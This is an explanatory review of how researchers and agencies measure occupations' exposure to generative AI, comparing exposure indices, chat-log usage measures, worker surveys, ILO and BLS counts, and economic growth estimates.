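Published indices differ in their raters, rubrics, weights and the technology they describe. The ILO research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) compares how closely exposure follows wages in several of them. Henseke and colleagues report how closely some of the same indices match their own ranking of British jobs. A dash means they did not include the index.

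| Index | What it measures | Correlation with wages | Rank correlation with the British index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Chance that computers can do the whole job | −0.56 | −0.58 |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | Suitability of tasks for machine learning | −0.07 | 0.21 |
| Webb | Overlap between AI patents and tasks | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Gmyrek and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4's scores for automation | 0.28 | – |
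| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks that a language model could speed up | 0.42 | 0.75 to 0.76 |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | AI capabilities matched to human abilities | 0.54 | 0.80 |

Frey and Osborne rated low-paid work as the most exposed, while the newer indices give the highest scores to better-paid work. Most of this reversal comes from the technology each team had in mind. In 2013 Frey and Osborne assumed that creative and social tasks would stay out of reach, so they gave their highest scores to groups such as office support and installation and repair. Eloundou and colleagues asked about software that reads and writes, which put business, computing and education near the top. Webb's scores are based on what companies patent, and many engineering jobs score highly.

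Even indices that describe similar technology can disagree because they define exposure differently. The ILO's 2023 scores and those of Eloundou and colleagues both relied on GPT-4. But if AI drafts a report that a manager must still rework, the task scores higher under Eloundou and colleagues' time-halving rule than under the ILO's rule. This may be why their scores follow wages more closely than the ILO's do.

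The ILO also rescales the indices to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. The average has a correlation of 0.30 with wages and is high for business, finance and computing occupations. It is hard to interpret because it blends forecasts about robots and older software with ratings of chatbots. The ILO warns that the indices are not interchangeable. For a question about generative AI, leaving out the older indices makes more sense than averaging them in.

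### Scores from 2023

Researchers still use the 2023 ratings, although AI has changed a great deal since GPT-4 produced them. Mouchel and colleagues cite one example, a study of young workers' jobs that Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors last revised in August 2026. Anthropic's measure of Claude use also counts a task only if its 2023 score was at least 0.5. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that an October 2025 report by Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff includes the most exposed occupations under the 2023 method.

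GPT-4's ratings are probably too high for some tasks and too low for others. When Mouchel and colleagues sorted their calibrated scores back into classes, about 35 percent of tasks ended up in a different class from the one GPT-4 had given them. Of the tasks GPT-4 had put in E2, 18 percent moved up to E1, including lawyers' preparation of legal briefs and judges' reading of pleadings, and 41 percent moved down to E0, including architects' visits to building sites.

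Like the ILO's lower clerical scores, the drops must come from stricter scoring, so new ratings are a poor measure of progress. The seven models' average task score is a third higher than GPT-4's in 2023 without the extra evidence and about a tenth lower with it. Scores did not rise steadily across the nine models in the British study either. Average exposure fell from 0.40 to 0.29 between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while OpenAI's models went from 0.35 up to 0.46 and back to 0.35.

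Old scores have one advantage for studies of what happened after ChatGPT, because later events could not have influenced them. A model trained in 2026 was trained on text about how people use AI, which may affect its ratings. Henseke and colleagues tested this by comparing older and newer models from the same company. In one of six comparisons, the newer model gave higher ratings than the older one to the tasks that people most often bring to Claude. The 2023 scores are therefore defensible for studying hiring since 2022, but not for deciding which workers need training now.

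New ratings are cheap to produce. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues spent $250 on the comparisons behind the time weights for 876 occupations. Mouchel and colleagues have set up their index to update on a schedule, and they keep each dated release so that users can compare scores task by task. To save computing, they rate a task again in an update only if the five most relevant passages about it have changed. If AI gets better at a task that journalists and researchers rarely write about, the task's score will stay the same until someone replaces the models or the rubric and rates everything again.

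## Exposure scores compared with actual use of AI at work

Exposure scores are opinions about what AI can do, even when researchers repeat the scoring. To check them, researchers have studied logs of people's conversations with chatbots, asked workers whether they use AI, and had experienced workers grade its output.

### Microsoft's Copilot conversations

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed 200,000 anonymized American conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from the first nine months of 2024. They drew half at random. In the other half, the user had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which helped the researchers check how well Copilot had done.

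Tomlinson and colleagues classified each conversation twice, by the user's goal and by the AI's action. When someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI's action is to train someone to use it. The goal is relevant to jobs that involve printing documents, and the action to jobs that involve teaching others to do it. In 40 percent of conversations, the goal and the action had no work activity in common. The researchers don't treat goals as augmentation and actions as automation, because a firm whose software developers become 50 percent more productive could hire more of them or fewer.

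The researchers had GPT-4o match the conversations with O\*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities" instead of its 18,796 tasks. They did not know the users' occupations, and more than 30 occupations have their own programming tasks, so a chat about code could belong to any of them. A single activity covers programming in all of these jobs.

An occupation's "AI applicability score" adds up its activities *j*:

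a = Σ w(j) × [1 if f(j) ≥ 0.05%, otherwise 0] × c(j) × s(j).

Here w(j) is the activity's weight in the occupation, from O\*NET's importance and relevance ratings, and f(j) is its share of all Copilot activity. The term c(j) is the share of conversations in which the AI completed the user's task, and s(j) is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Language models judged both. Suppose an activity makes up 20 percent of a job and is common enough on Copilot to count. If the AI completes the task in 85 percent of the conversations and could handle at least a moderate part of the activity in half of them, the activity adds 0.2 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.085 to the score. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate the score separately for goals and for actions, then average the two.

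The 0.05 percent cut-off hardly affects how occupations rank, but it largely determines how many workers appear to have, say, half of their work covered. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore use the score only to compare occupations. They argue that usage data alone can't provide a reliable figure like the 19 percent of workers that Eloundou and colleagues reported as having at least half of their tasks affected.

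The applicability score has a correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 exposure scores across occupations, and 0.91 across the broadest occupational groups. This supports the 2023 scores, since no exposure rating went into the calculation and the users chose what to ask. But the applicability score does not measure use in any particular job. For example, a student who has Copilot polish an essay raises the score of every occupation that involves editing.

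### Anthropic's measure of observed exposure

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic combined O\*NET's task list and the 2023 beta scores with records of how people used Claude in August and November 2025. They built the resulting measure, "observed exposure", to study unemployment and hiring. It counts only work-related use.

1. The task scores 0 if it accounts for less than 0.0025 percent of Claude traffic, which is about 100 queries.
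2. It also scores 0 if its 2023 beta value is below 0.5, as it is for about 44 percent of tasks.
3. Any other task scores 0.5 + 0.5 × the automated share of its use.

Fully automated use counts in full toward an occupation's score, and use that only assists a person counts half. The score is the average over the occupation's tasks, weighted by the share of time each takes.

The figures below, for an accounting clerk with three tasks, are invented.

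| Task | Share of time | 2023 beta value | Claude queries | Automated share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters to suppliers | 20% | 1 | 400 | 40% | 0.7 |
| Matching payments to invoices | 50% | 0.5 | 60 | 40% | 0 |
| Settling disputes by telephone | 30% | 0 | 500 | 10% | 0 |

The clerk's observed exposure is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Payments score 0 because too few people use Claude for them. Telephone disputes score 0 because the 2023 raters thought AI couldn't help with them, even though clerks often ask Claude how to argue their case.

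That second rule makes any comparison with the 2023 scores partly circular. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) therefore treats the measure as a "hybrid" of exposure and use. An occupation's observed exposure cannot exceed the share of the job the raters considered feasible, so the measure may reveal tasks they overrated but not tasks they underrated. A high correlation between observed exposure and the 2023 scores would be weak evidence for either measure.

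The unfiltered usage figures are a fairer test. Massenkoff and McCrory report that 97 percent of Claude use was for tasks with a beta value of 0.5 or 1, and 68 percent was for tasks with a value of 1. About one task in seven has a value of 1, so these tasks get roughly five times their proportional share of use. The 2023 raters seem to have been good at recognizing tasks that people would not use a chatbot for.

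The best-known result is that language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there is 33 percent. Part of this gap comes from the formula for observed exposure. If people used Claude for every feasible task but always as an assistant, observed exposure would still be only 47 percent.

Massenkoff and McCrory attribute the gap between exposure scores and actual use to the limits of current models, legal constraints, the need for special software and the time people spend checking results. For example, the 2023 raters considered authorizing drug refills fully exposed, but the task never appeared in the Claude data. They acknowledge that every step of their method involved a judgement call, such as how much extra weight to give automated use, but found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed when they made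 other choices.

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, object that a chat log describes a company's customers rather than the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 percent of American jobs but 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of those on business accounts. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs and account for 0.7 percent of conversations. Yin and Ogut measure this selection as

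ψ = an occupation's share of conversations / its share of employment,

which is about 9 for computing jobs on the consumer service, 15 on the business service and 0.08 for food preparation. They propose dividing each occupation's usage score by ψ.

The choice of data can greatly affect the results. When Yin and Ogut switched from Claude's consumer data to its business data and kept everything else the same, their estimate of AI's effect on employment changed sign. In their hypothetical example, a $10 billion retraining fund that followed a ranking based on platform use would spend 39 percent of its money on occupations that do not count as exposed once the ranking reflects the workforce.

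Dividing by ψ corrects for which occupations use a platform, but not for which tasks they use it for. The correction also relies on guesses about users' occupations, because Claude's classifier isn't given their jobs and infers the occupation from the task. It may therefore count an accountant who writes a short program as a programmer.

### A survey of American workers

Surveys can include people who don't use AI at all. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) pools four waves, from August 2025 to May 2026, of the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Of the 19,030 respondents, 14,655 had a job. The respondents came from a commercial panel that anyone can join online, but the researchers weighted the answers to match the government's main household survey.

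Respondents typed in their job title and picked the closest match from a list. The survey then showed them the ten most important activities that O\*NET lists for that occupation. They ticked the ones they did, and AI users then marked those for which generative AI regularly helped. For each activity, the adoption rate is

number of workers who use AI for it / number of workers who do it.

The measure of actual use is the share of workers in each occupation who use generative AI at all in their job. By May 2026, 45 percent of all workers did.

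Adoption ranged from 5 percent of animal caretakers to 87 percent of computer and information research scientists. More than four-fifths of occupations had rates above 20 percent, but only about one in six exceeded 70 percent. Rates for single activities were lower. The highest was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information, and fewer than 3 percent of activities had rates above 50 percent. Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow".

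They then compared these rates with earlier exposure scores. The table gives the share of the variation in adoption that each score explains. The 2023 scores come from GPT-4. A dash means the score exists only for occupations.

| Exposure score | Across occupations | Across work activities |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, direct exposure | 5% | 7% |
| 2023, beta score | 40% | 34% |
| 2023, full credit for E2 | 50% | 44% |
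| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 53% | – |
| Webb | 23% | – |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | 1% | – |

Direct exposure barely predicts who uses AI. Among the 2023 scores, the one that gives full credit for software built on top of the model predicts use best. This makes sense because companies had built much of that software by the time of the survey. The result also suggests that the British estimate of the credit for such software (E2), about a third, is now too low, although that estimate used labels from other models.

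The index by Felten and his co-authors does slightly better, even though it dates from 2021 and scores abilities instead of tasks. Detailed task ratings therefore seem no better than a much simpler method for ranking occupations by adoption.

Even the best exposure scores are weak predictors of whether an individual worker uses AI. A worker's exact occupation explains 18 percent of the variation in whether workers use AI, and the two best scores explain 8 or 9 percent. When Bick and colleagues examined each activity that each worker did, the activity alone explained 11 percent of the variation in use, and adding the worker's identity raised this to 44 percent. Some people use AI for much of their work while colleagues with the same tasks do not use it at all, and differences in age, sex, race and education explain very little of this variation.

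Experience may be one reason. People who had already used AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more activities than newer users did, after controls for occupation and other characteristics. Enthusiasts start early, so this comparison alone cannot separate learning from enthusiasm. To address this, Bick and colleagues predicted each worker's use of AI from its use by other people who do the same activities. They estimate that a 10-percentage-point rise in a worker's use of AI for other activities raises the chance of using it for a given activity by 5 to 7 points. This supports the learning explanation, provided that enthusiasts don't tend to take jobs with more AI-friendly activities within the same broad occupational group.

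### Why chat logs and the survey disagree

Bick and colleagues also calculated the share of AI use that goes to each of O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, both in their survey and in logs from ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. The survey's shares correlate at 0.11 with ChatGPT's, 0.34 with Claude's and 0.10 with Copilot's. Correlations among the three sets of logs are nearly as low, from 0.08 to 0.38.

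An activity's share of chats depends on three things:

share of chats = (how common the activity is × share of workers who use AI for it × chats needed each time) / all chats.

An activity can dominate the logs because many people do it, because most of them use AI for it, or because it takes a lot of prompting. Companies also count usage differently. Each message is counted separately in the ChatGPT data, while a whole conversation is counted once in the Claude and Copilot data.

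The largest discrepancies come from a few activities. The table lists the top activity from each of the four sources, with its share of AI use in all four. The last column gives the share of workers whose occupation includes the activity in O\*NET.

| Work activity | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers with this activity in O\*NET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
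| Designing software and computer systems | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Looking up information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Running an organization's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

Far more than 2.4 percent of workers edit documents, but O\*NET lists editing separately for only a few occupations. It usually includes editing in a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a contract. A classifier given a chat about improving a paragraph can't determine whether the paragraph belongs to a contract or a grant application, so it assigns the generic activity. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks for help analysing research data. The right match would be "Research topics in area of expertise", but the classifier may assign a data analysis activity that O\*NET does not list for economics professors.

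Ten activities account for 46 to 61 percent of use in the logs, compared with 22 percent in the survey. Occupation scores based on the logs will therefore be too high for editors, because other people's editing is counted as theirs, and too low for the professors and lawyers who did some of that editing. Massenkoff and McCrory divide the count among tasks with very similar wording, which helps when O\*NET lists an activity several times but not when it omits the activity from most jobs that involve it. An index calibrated to Claude use, like one version of the index by Mouchel and colleagues, has the same error.

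The survey has the opposite problem, because respondents could only report AI use for the ten activities on their screen. A professor who uses ChatGPT mainly to edit could not report that, so the survey's 0.1 percent depends on O\*NET's wording as much as ChatGPT's 15.1 percent does. Earlier waves of the survey asked about basic activities instead, and writing was the most common use, as it is in the ChatGPT data. Chat logs are probably the better source for what people type into a chatbot, while surveys are probably better for finding out which workers use one.

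Generic activities may also explain why most Claude use falls on tasks with direct exposure (E1), even though direct exposure predicts adoption poorly in the survey. It is easy to recognize that a chatbot can edit text or write code alone. If classifiers assign too many chats to such tasks, they will overstate the share of use that falls under E1.

### Adoption in Europe

The best evidence for Europe is older. Golo Henseke's *From Exposure to Adoption* uses the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, in which interviewers spoke in person to about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly in the first half of that year. They asked whether workers used AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", giving ChatGPT and similar tools as examples. This wording could include some software that isn't generative AI, but the answers correlate strongly with separate data on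 how many businesses use AI (0.86 across industries and countries).

Henseke scored occupations by applying a version of the 2023 rubric to the tasks in an OECD survey of adults, then sorted workers into five groups by exposure. In the least exposed group, 1.5 percent of workers used AI, compared with nearly 25 percent in the most exposed. Overall, 12 percent of workers used AI, with national rates ranging from under 3 percent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

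About half of the relationship between exposure and adoption comes from differences in skills, equipment and workplaces that tend to go with exposed occupations. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure is associated with an increase of 10.1 percentage points in adoption. This falls to 6.6 points after controlling for education, seniority and computer use, and to 4.9 points after also controlling for industry, workplace size and employment status.

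Among people in equally exposed occupations, those with higher education, more abstract work or more say in how their workplace operates were more likely to use AI. The size of the workplace made no difference. Men used AI more than women, 13.8 percent against 9.7 percent, and most of that gap was in the most exposed occupations. Exposure predicted adoption better in countries where more people use computers at work and more receive training.

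The differences between countries are harder to interpret because each occupation has the same exposure score in all 35 countries. Low adoption in a poorer country may therefore reflect the kind of task differences that Lewandowski and colleagues measured rather than reluctance to use AI.

Henseke also looked at whether AI had changed workers' tasks. In the survey, 24 percent of workers said that technology had removed some of their tasks and 34 percent said that it had created new ones, but he found no clear effect of AI adoption on either. The questions covered technology in general. Most of the interviews took place less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, so the result is best understood as evidence about the start of adoption.

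### Workers' grades for AI output

Data on use can't show whether AI does a task well, since people may use a poor tool or ignore a good one. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, tests directly how well AI does tasks. It reports preliminary results from more than 17,000 evaluations covering over 3,000 O\*NET tasks. No other study so far has come as close to having people who do the work validate exposure scores.

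The evaluation had these steps.

1. GPT-4 screened O\*NET's tasks, and the researchers kept those for which it estimated that a language model could save at least 10 percent of the time.
2. They wrote two concrete examples of each task.
3. Five language models, from a pool of more than 40, did each example.
4. People with relevant job experience judged whether the example was realistic and how long it would take a person. The researchers dropped unrealistic examples.
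5. The same people rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it. A 1 means starting again from scratch, a 6 means minor edits, a 7 is just good enough to use without edits, and a 9 is better than most workers would produce.

Mertens and colleagues count a rating of 7 or more as a success, and on average 60 percent of answers reached it. The success rate fell slowly as tasks got longer, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the time a task takes. According to their fitted curves, about 63 percent of answers for a one-hour task are good enough to use, 52 percent are of at least average quality and 28 percent are better than average.

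These averages cover models of different ages and sizes, including small ones from 2023. Leading models' success rate on tasks that take a person three or four hours rose from about 50 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 65 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5, are more than a year old, so current ones almost certainly do better. Mertens and colleagues projected average success rates of 80 to 95 percent on most text-based tasks by 2029 if progress continued at the same pace.

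Success rates by field do not follow the usual exposure ranking. Legal tasks had the lowest rate, 47 percent, and tasks in installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, 73 percent. This does not contradict the ranking, because the study left out tasks where AI was unlikely to save time. A mechanic's job involves few text-based tasks, and AI does most of them acceptably. An exposure score depends mainly on how many such tasks a job has, while the success rate measures how well AI does them.

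AI also doesn't need a high success rate for people to use it. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, half of the people whose work includes researching laws and precedents used AI for it. A lawyer can save time with an answer that needs some corrections. That answer would fail the test in the MIT study, but the task might still count as exposed under the 2023 rubric.

It is more lenient in other respects. An answer that is just good enough may be worse than what the worker would have produced. The written examples also include a clear description of the task, which real work often lacks. Mertens and colleagues warn that their results do not translate directly into shares of jobs that firms could automate, partly because fitting AI into a workplace has its own costs.

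The screening in step 1 limits the study in the same way that the 2023 filter limits Anthropic's measure. If GPT-4 wrongly judged that AI could not help with a task, no worker graded an answer to it. The study can therefore find exposed tasks that AI does badly, but not unexposed tasks that it does well.

### What a gap between exposure and use can mean

Bick and colleagues explain gaps with a simple model. Worker *i* uses AI for task *t* if

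g(t) > μ(t) + ξ(i) + ε(i,t),

where g(t) is the gain in productivity. The costs on the right are obstacles that come with the task, such as confidentiality rules (μ), obstacles that come with the worker, such as lack of practice (ξ), and anything particular to that worker doing that task (ε). An exposure score is a guess about g(t) alone. Use can fall short of it because the costs are high or because the guess was wrong.

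The model assumes that workers do the tasks on the list, so it does not account for gaps between predicted and actual use that a faulty task list might cause. Receptionists have the largest gap in the survey. Their exposure score predicts that 54 percent would use generative AI, but only 7.6 percent do.

Bick and colleagues think slow adoption is the most likely reason that clerical workers in general use AI less than their exposure scores would predict. These workers may have less practice with AI, little incentive to work faster, or an employer who forbids them to enter customers' data into a chatbot. If so, the scores accurately reflect what AI can do, and use should rise as these obstacles fall.

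The exposure score for receptionists could also be too high, since somebody still has to be at the desk to greet visitors, just as a flight attendant has to be there to announce a delay. If this is the main reason the score differs from actual use, better training will not close the gap. Receptionists could test whether the score is too high by grading AI's attempts at their tasks, as the workers in the MIT study did.

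Exposure scores could also differ from actual use because the task list misdescribes the job. On average, respondents ticked only 4.7 of the ten activities that O\*NET lists as most important for their occupation. Some probably hurried or chose the wrong job title, but the figure is low enough to suggest that many people's work differs a good deal from the official description. A receptionist who spends most of the day with visitors may have little use for AI, even if AI could do every clerical task on the list. Identifying such differences would require interviews or records of working time, since a better estimate of AI's abilities would not reveal them.

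Low use among workers may hide automation. Customer service representatives rank second in Anthropic's measure and data entry keyers third, largely because companies connect Claude to their own software to do tasks from these jobs. In the survey, only 30 percent of customer service representatives and 27 percent of data entry keyers said they used generative AI. Both sources could be right, because an employer's chatbot can reduce the number of calls representatives take without any of them using AI.

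Slow adoption cannot explain why some workers use AI more than their exposure scores predict. Among construction equipment operators, 61 percent said they used generative AI, compared with the 20 percent predicted from their exposure score. Bick and colleagues suggest that people in such jobs have more freedom to try new tools. Small samples are another possible reason, since the survey included any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and a sample of 20 would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. Operators who join online panels may also be more interested in computers than their colleagues. If the figure is roughly right, though, either the 2023 raters underestimated what AI can do for these workers, or the operators use it for planning and paperwork that their official task list barely covers.

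## Counting exposed jobs and projecting effects from the scores

Few countries have surveys of AI use as detailed as the American one. Governments and international organizations therefore still count the people in occupations with high exposure scores to estimate how many workers generative AI could affect.

### From scores to headcounts

The count needs a list of exposed occupations and the number of people in each:

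exposed share = Σ L(k) × x(k) / Σ L(k),

where L(k) is the number of workers in occupation *k*, and x(k) is 1 if the occupation counts as exposed and 0 if it does not.

Gmyrek and colleagues count an occupation as exposed if it falls into any of the ILO's four gradients, and 112 occupations do. Their employment figures come from the ILO's collection of national labour force surveys, in which statistical offices ask households about their work. For countries without detailed data, a statistical model estimates how many people hold each job, so the global count depends partly on these estimates.

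The yes-or-no rule can produce odd results. The table uses the ILO's scores and an invented town of 100 workers, where ten taxi drivers retrain as lawyers.

| Occupation | ILO score | Counts as exposed? | Workers before | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 0.64 | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Taxi drivers | 0.28 | Yes | 20 | 10 |
| Lawyers | 0.36 | No | 10 | 20 |
| Roofers | 0.13 | No | 60 | 60 |
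| **Exposed share of workers** | | | **30%** | **20%** |
| **Average score** | | | **0.23** | **0.24** |

The exposed share falls by a third even though the average score rises slightly. Taxi drivers count as exposed because a few of their tasks score highly, while lawyers don't because all their tasks have middling scores. A headcount also gives every worker in an exposed occupation the same weight, so a taxi driver adds as much to the total as an accounting clerk.

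### The ILO's global count

By this method, 24 percent of workers worldwide are in exposed occupations, and 3.3 percent are in Gradient 4, the highest. A dash in the table means the ILO study's text has no figure.

| Workers | Any gradient | Gradient 4 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 24% | 3.3% |
| World, women | – | 4.7% |
| World, men | about 20% | 2.4% |
| High-income countries | 34% | – |
| High-income countries, women | 41% | 9.6% |
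| High-income countries, men | 28% | 3.5% |
| Low-income countries | 11% | – |

Women are more exposed than men mainly because so many of them do clerical work. The difference is smaller in poorer countries, which have fewer clerical, financial and customer service jobs. In high-income countries, about half of exposed employment is in the top two exposure gradients.

The ILO gives an occupation the same score in every country, so the whole gap between 11 and 34 percent comes from differences in the jobs people hold. If tasks within an occupation differ between countries as much as Lewandowski and colleagues found, the true gap is wider, and 11 percent is probably too high for low-income countries.

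Regional counts can be very similar to the global one. In July 2026 the Thai news site RYT9 reported ILO figures showing that nearly 80 million workers in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (22.9 percent) are in exposed occupations and 11.7 million (3.3 percent) are in the top exposure group. About 67 percent are in occupations with no exposure.

Gmyrek and colleagues call their figures an "upper threshold", the share of employment that generative AI could affect if employers adopted it fully. Many employers lack reliable electricity, broadband, skilled staff or money for the tools. Customers and managers may also reject the technology. For example, few people may want an avatar to read the evening news, and a bank may want a person to approve mortgages even if software could.

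This upper limit applies only to AI as it was at the start of 2025, and a new count could well exceed 24 percent. The figures also leave out jobs that AI might create.

The ILO's 2023 study put 31.5 percent of world employment in its three affected groups, including 2.3 percent in the group most open to automation. The 2025 total is almost eight percentage points lower, even though AI had improved by then. The drop, like the fall in clerical scores, must come largely from the change in method.

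### Australia's two scores

Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency that advises on the country's workforce, scores each occupation separately for automation and augmentation. A time-saving score like the one from Eloundou and colleagues does not distinguish between the two.

Jobs and Skills Australia's *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025) combines these scores with the 2021 census to compare groups of workers. The average automation score is 0.41 for women and 0.34 for men, and 7 percent of women and 1 percent of men work in occupations with high automation exposure. The average augmentation scores are nearly equal, at 0.64 for women and 0.62 for men. The agency also sorts the scores into levels, shown here for some of the most common jobs among women.

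| Occupation | Automation | Augmentation | Share of working women |
|---|---|---|---|
| General clerks | High | Medium | 3.7% |
| Receptionists | Medium | Medium | 2.6% |
| Registered nurses | Low | Medium | 4.0% |
| Office managers | Low | High | 1.7% |
| Child carers | Very low | Medium | 2.7% |
| Aged and disabled carers | Very low | Low | 3.0% |

The automation levels separate these jobs well, but the augmentation levels are less helpful because general clerks, nurses, child carers, truck drivers and carpenters all get "medium". A single score would hide the difference between office managers, whom AI is more likely to assist, and general clerks, whose tasks it is more likely to take over.

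The agency wants to know whether AI will reduce or worsen existing inequalities, so it also looks at how easily people could move to another occupation. It puts 62 percent of women in occupations with higher augmentation potential, compared with 46 percent of men and 27 percent of workers aged 15 to 24. Most of these women, 51 percent of all women, are also in occupations that people can leave fairly easily. Young workers are more often sales assistants, kitchenhands and waiters, jobs with less augmentation potential but many routes into other occupations.

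The boundary between "higher" and "lower" augmentation seems to fall within the medium level, since the agency puts nurses in the higher group and sales assistants in the lower one, though both are rated medium. Sales assistant is the most common occupation among both women and young people, so a slightly different cut-off could change these shares a good deal.

### The US exposure categories

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its own measure, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, on August 27, 2026, alongside its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. The categories draw on five outside sources, and BLS did not score any tasks itself. Three of the sources estimate what AI could do, and two use records of conversations with Claude and Copilot.

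The sources use different scales, so the BLS compares occupations by rank. The 2023 ratings include six scores for each occupation, three from people and three from GPT-4, and the BLS takes the median of their percentile ranks. An occupation at the 60th, 64th, 70th, 74th, 80th and 85th percentiles would get 72, halfway between 70 and 74.

The BLS then sorts occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. Firefighters, dental hygienists and housekeeping cleaners are rated low, while web developers, customer service representatives and personal financial advisors are very high. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the top category contains 206 occupations. That is about a quarter of the roughly 800 the BLS covers, so the agency may have divided the ranking into four equal parts.

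Ranking occupations avoids the problem that the choice of a fixed cut-off can change the number of exposed jobs tenfold. But ranks can't show whether exposure is growing. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, no occupation would change category. Categories based on ranks also can't be used for a national count like the ILO's, because "very high" only means higher than most other occupations.

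Combining estimates of what AI can do with records of use makes the middle categories harder to interpret. An occupation could be moderate because AI can do little of the work, or because AI could do much of it but few people use it for that work. The low category is clearer, as Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, because AI can do few of the tasks in these occupations and people have rarely used language models for them. He also cites a Budget Lab at Yale comparison of seven exposure measures, which agreed closely about plumbers and disagreed more about jobs near the top of the ranking.

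The BLS offers the categories to complement its projections and help with career planning. It warns that they do not distinguish automation from augmentation and are not forecasts of employment, wages, productivity or adoption. California's Employment Development Department plans to combine such measures with the state's employment data to monitor changes in the labour market.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) makes limited use of exposure scores in its employment projections. According to BLS slides, it used the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, and later the scores by Eloundou and colleagues, to choose which occupations its staff should study. The staff then adjust an occupation's projection only where they find convincing evidence. The main assumption, stated in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, is that technology and productivity will advance about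 as fast as in the past, though the BLS acknowledges that AI might break this pattern.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects in *Employment Projections* (2026) that the number of jobs will grow 3.5 percent by 2035, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million. These are the projections for a few occupations, as TechInformed and Nordqvist report them.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2025–35 | Main reason the BLS gives |
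|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | +18% | Ageing population and demand for care at home |
| Web developers | nearly +4% | – |
| Food preparation workers | −3% | Businesses buy ingredients already washed and cut |
| Customer service representatives | −5% | Computers will handle more conversations |
| Telephone operators | nearly −28% | Automated phone systems |

Web developers and customer service representatives are both in the very high exposure category, yet the BLS expects web developer jobs to grow and customer service jobs to fall by 141,800. The expected decline in food preparation has nothing to do with AI. Even a strong match between the categories and the projections would be poor evidence that exposure predicts job losses, because the BLS used exposure scores to help decide where to look for the effects of AI.

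### From exposed tasks to economic growth

Economists have also used exposure scores to estimate how much AI will add to the whole economy. The best-known calculation is in Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It relies on Hulten's theorem, under which making an activity cheaper raises the economy's productivity by roughly the percentage cost saving times the activity's share of the economy. For example, if a tenth of the economy becomes 20 percent cheaper to run, overall productivity rises by about 2 percent.

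Acemoglu estimated the gain over ten years from three numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those profitable to automate × cost saving.

| Term | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed, weighted by pay | 19.9% | Ratings by Eloundou and colleagues |
| Exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate within ten years | 23% | An MIT study of computer vision |
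| Saving in total cost per task | 14.4% | Experiments with writers and customer service agents |

Multiplying the first two terms gives the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent. The experiments found average savings of about 27 percent in labour costs, and labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total cost of the tasks falls by 14.4 percent. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives about 0.66 percent more output from the same labour and capital after ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year.

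Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. A good short business text is easy to recognize, while diagnosing an unusual illness depends on context and may have no clear measure of success. The estimate falls to 0.53 percent if the savings on such hard tasks are smaller.

Other economists have kept the formula but disputed its inputs. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used other published values for the same three terms and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Their median for one year is about as large as Acemoglu's total for ten years. *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), an OECD study by Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points a year.

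The 23 percent is probably the weakest of Acemoglu's numbers. The MIT researchers studied image-recognition systems, which a firm had to train for each purpose at considerable expense. A firm that subscribes to a general chatbot avoids most of that cost. If every exposed task were profitable to automate, the ten-year gain would be 0.199 × 0.144, or 2.9 percent. If half of all tasks were also exposed, as Eloundou and colleagues estimated for language models with added software, the gain would be about 7 percent. Both calculations use the savings that researchers measured with 2023 AI models, and those savings also seem too low for current models.

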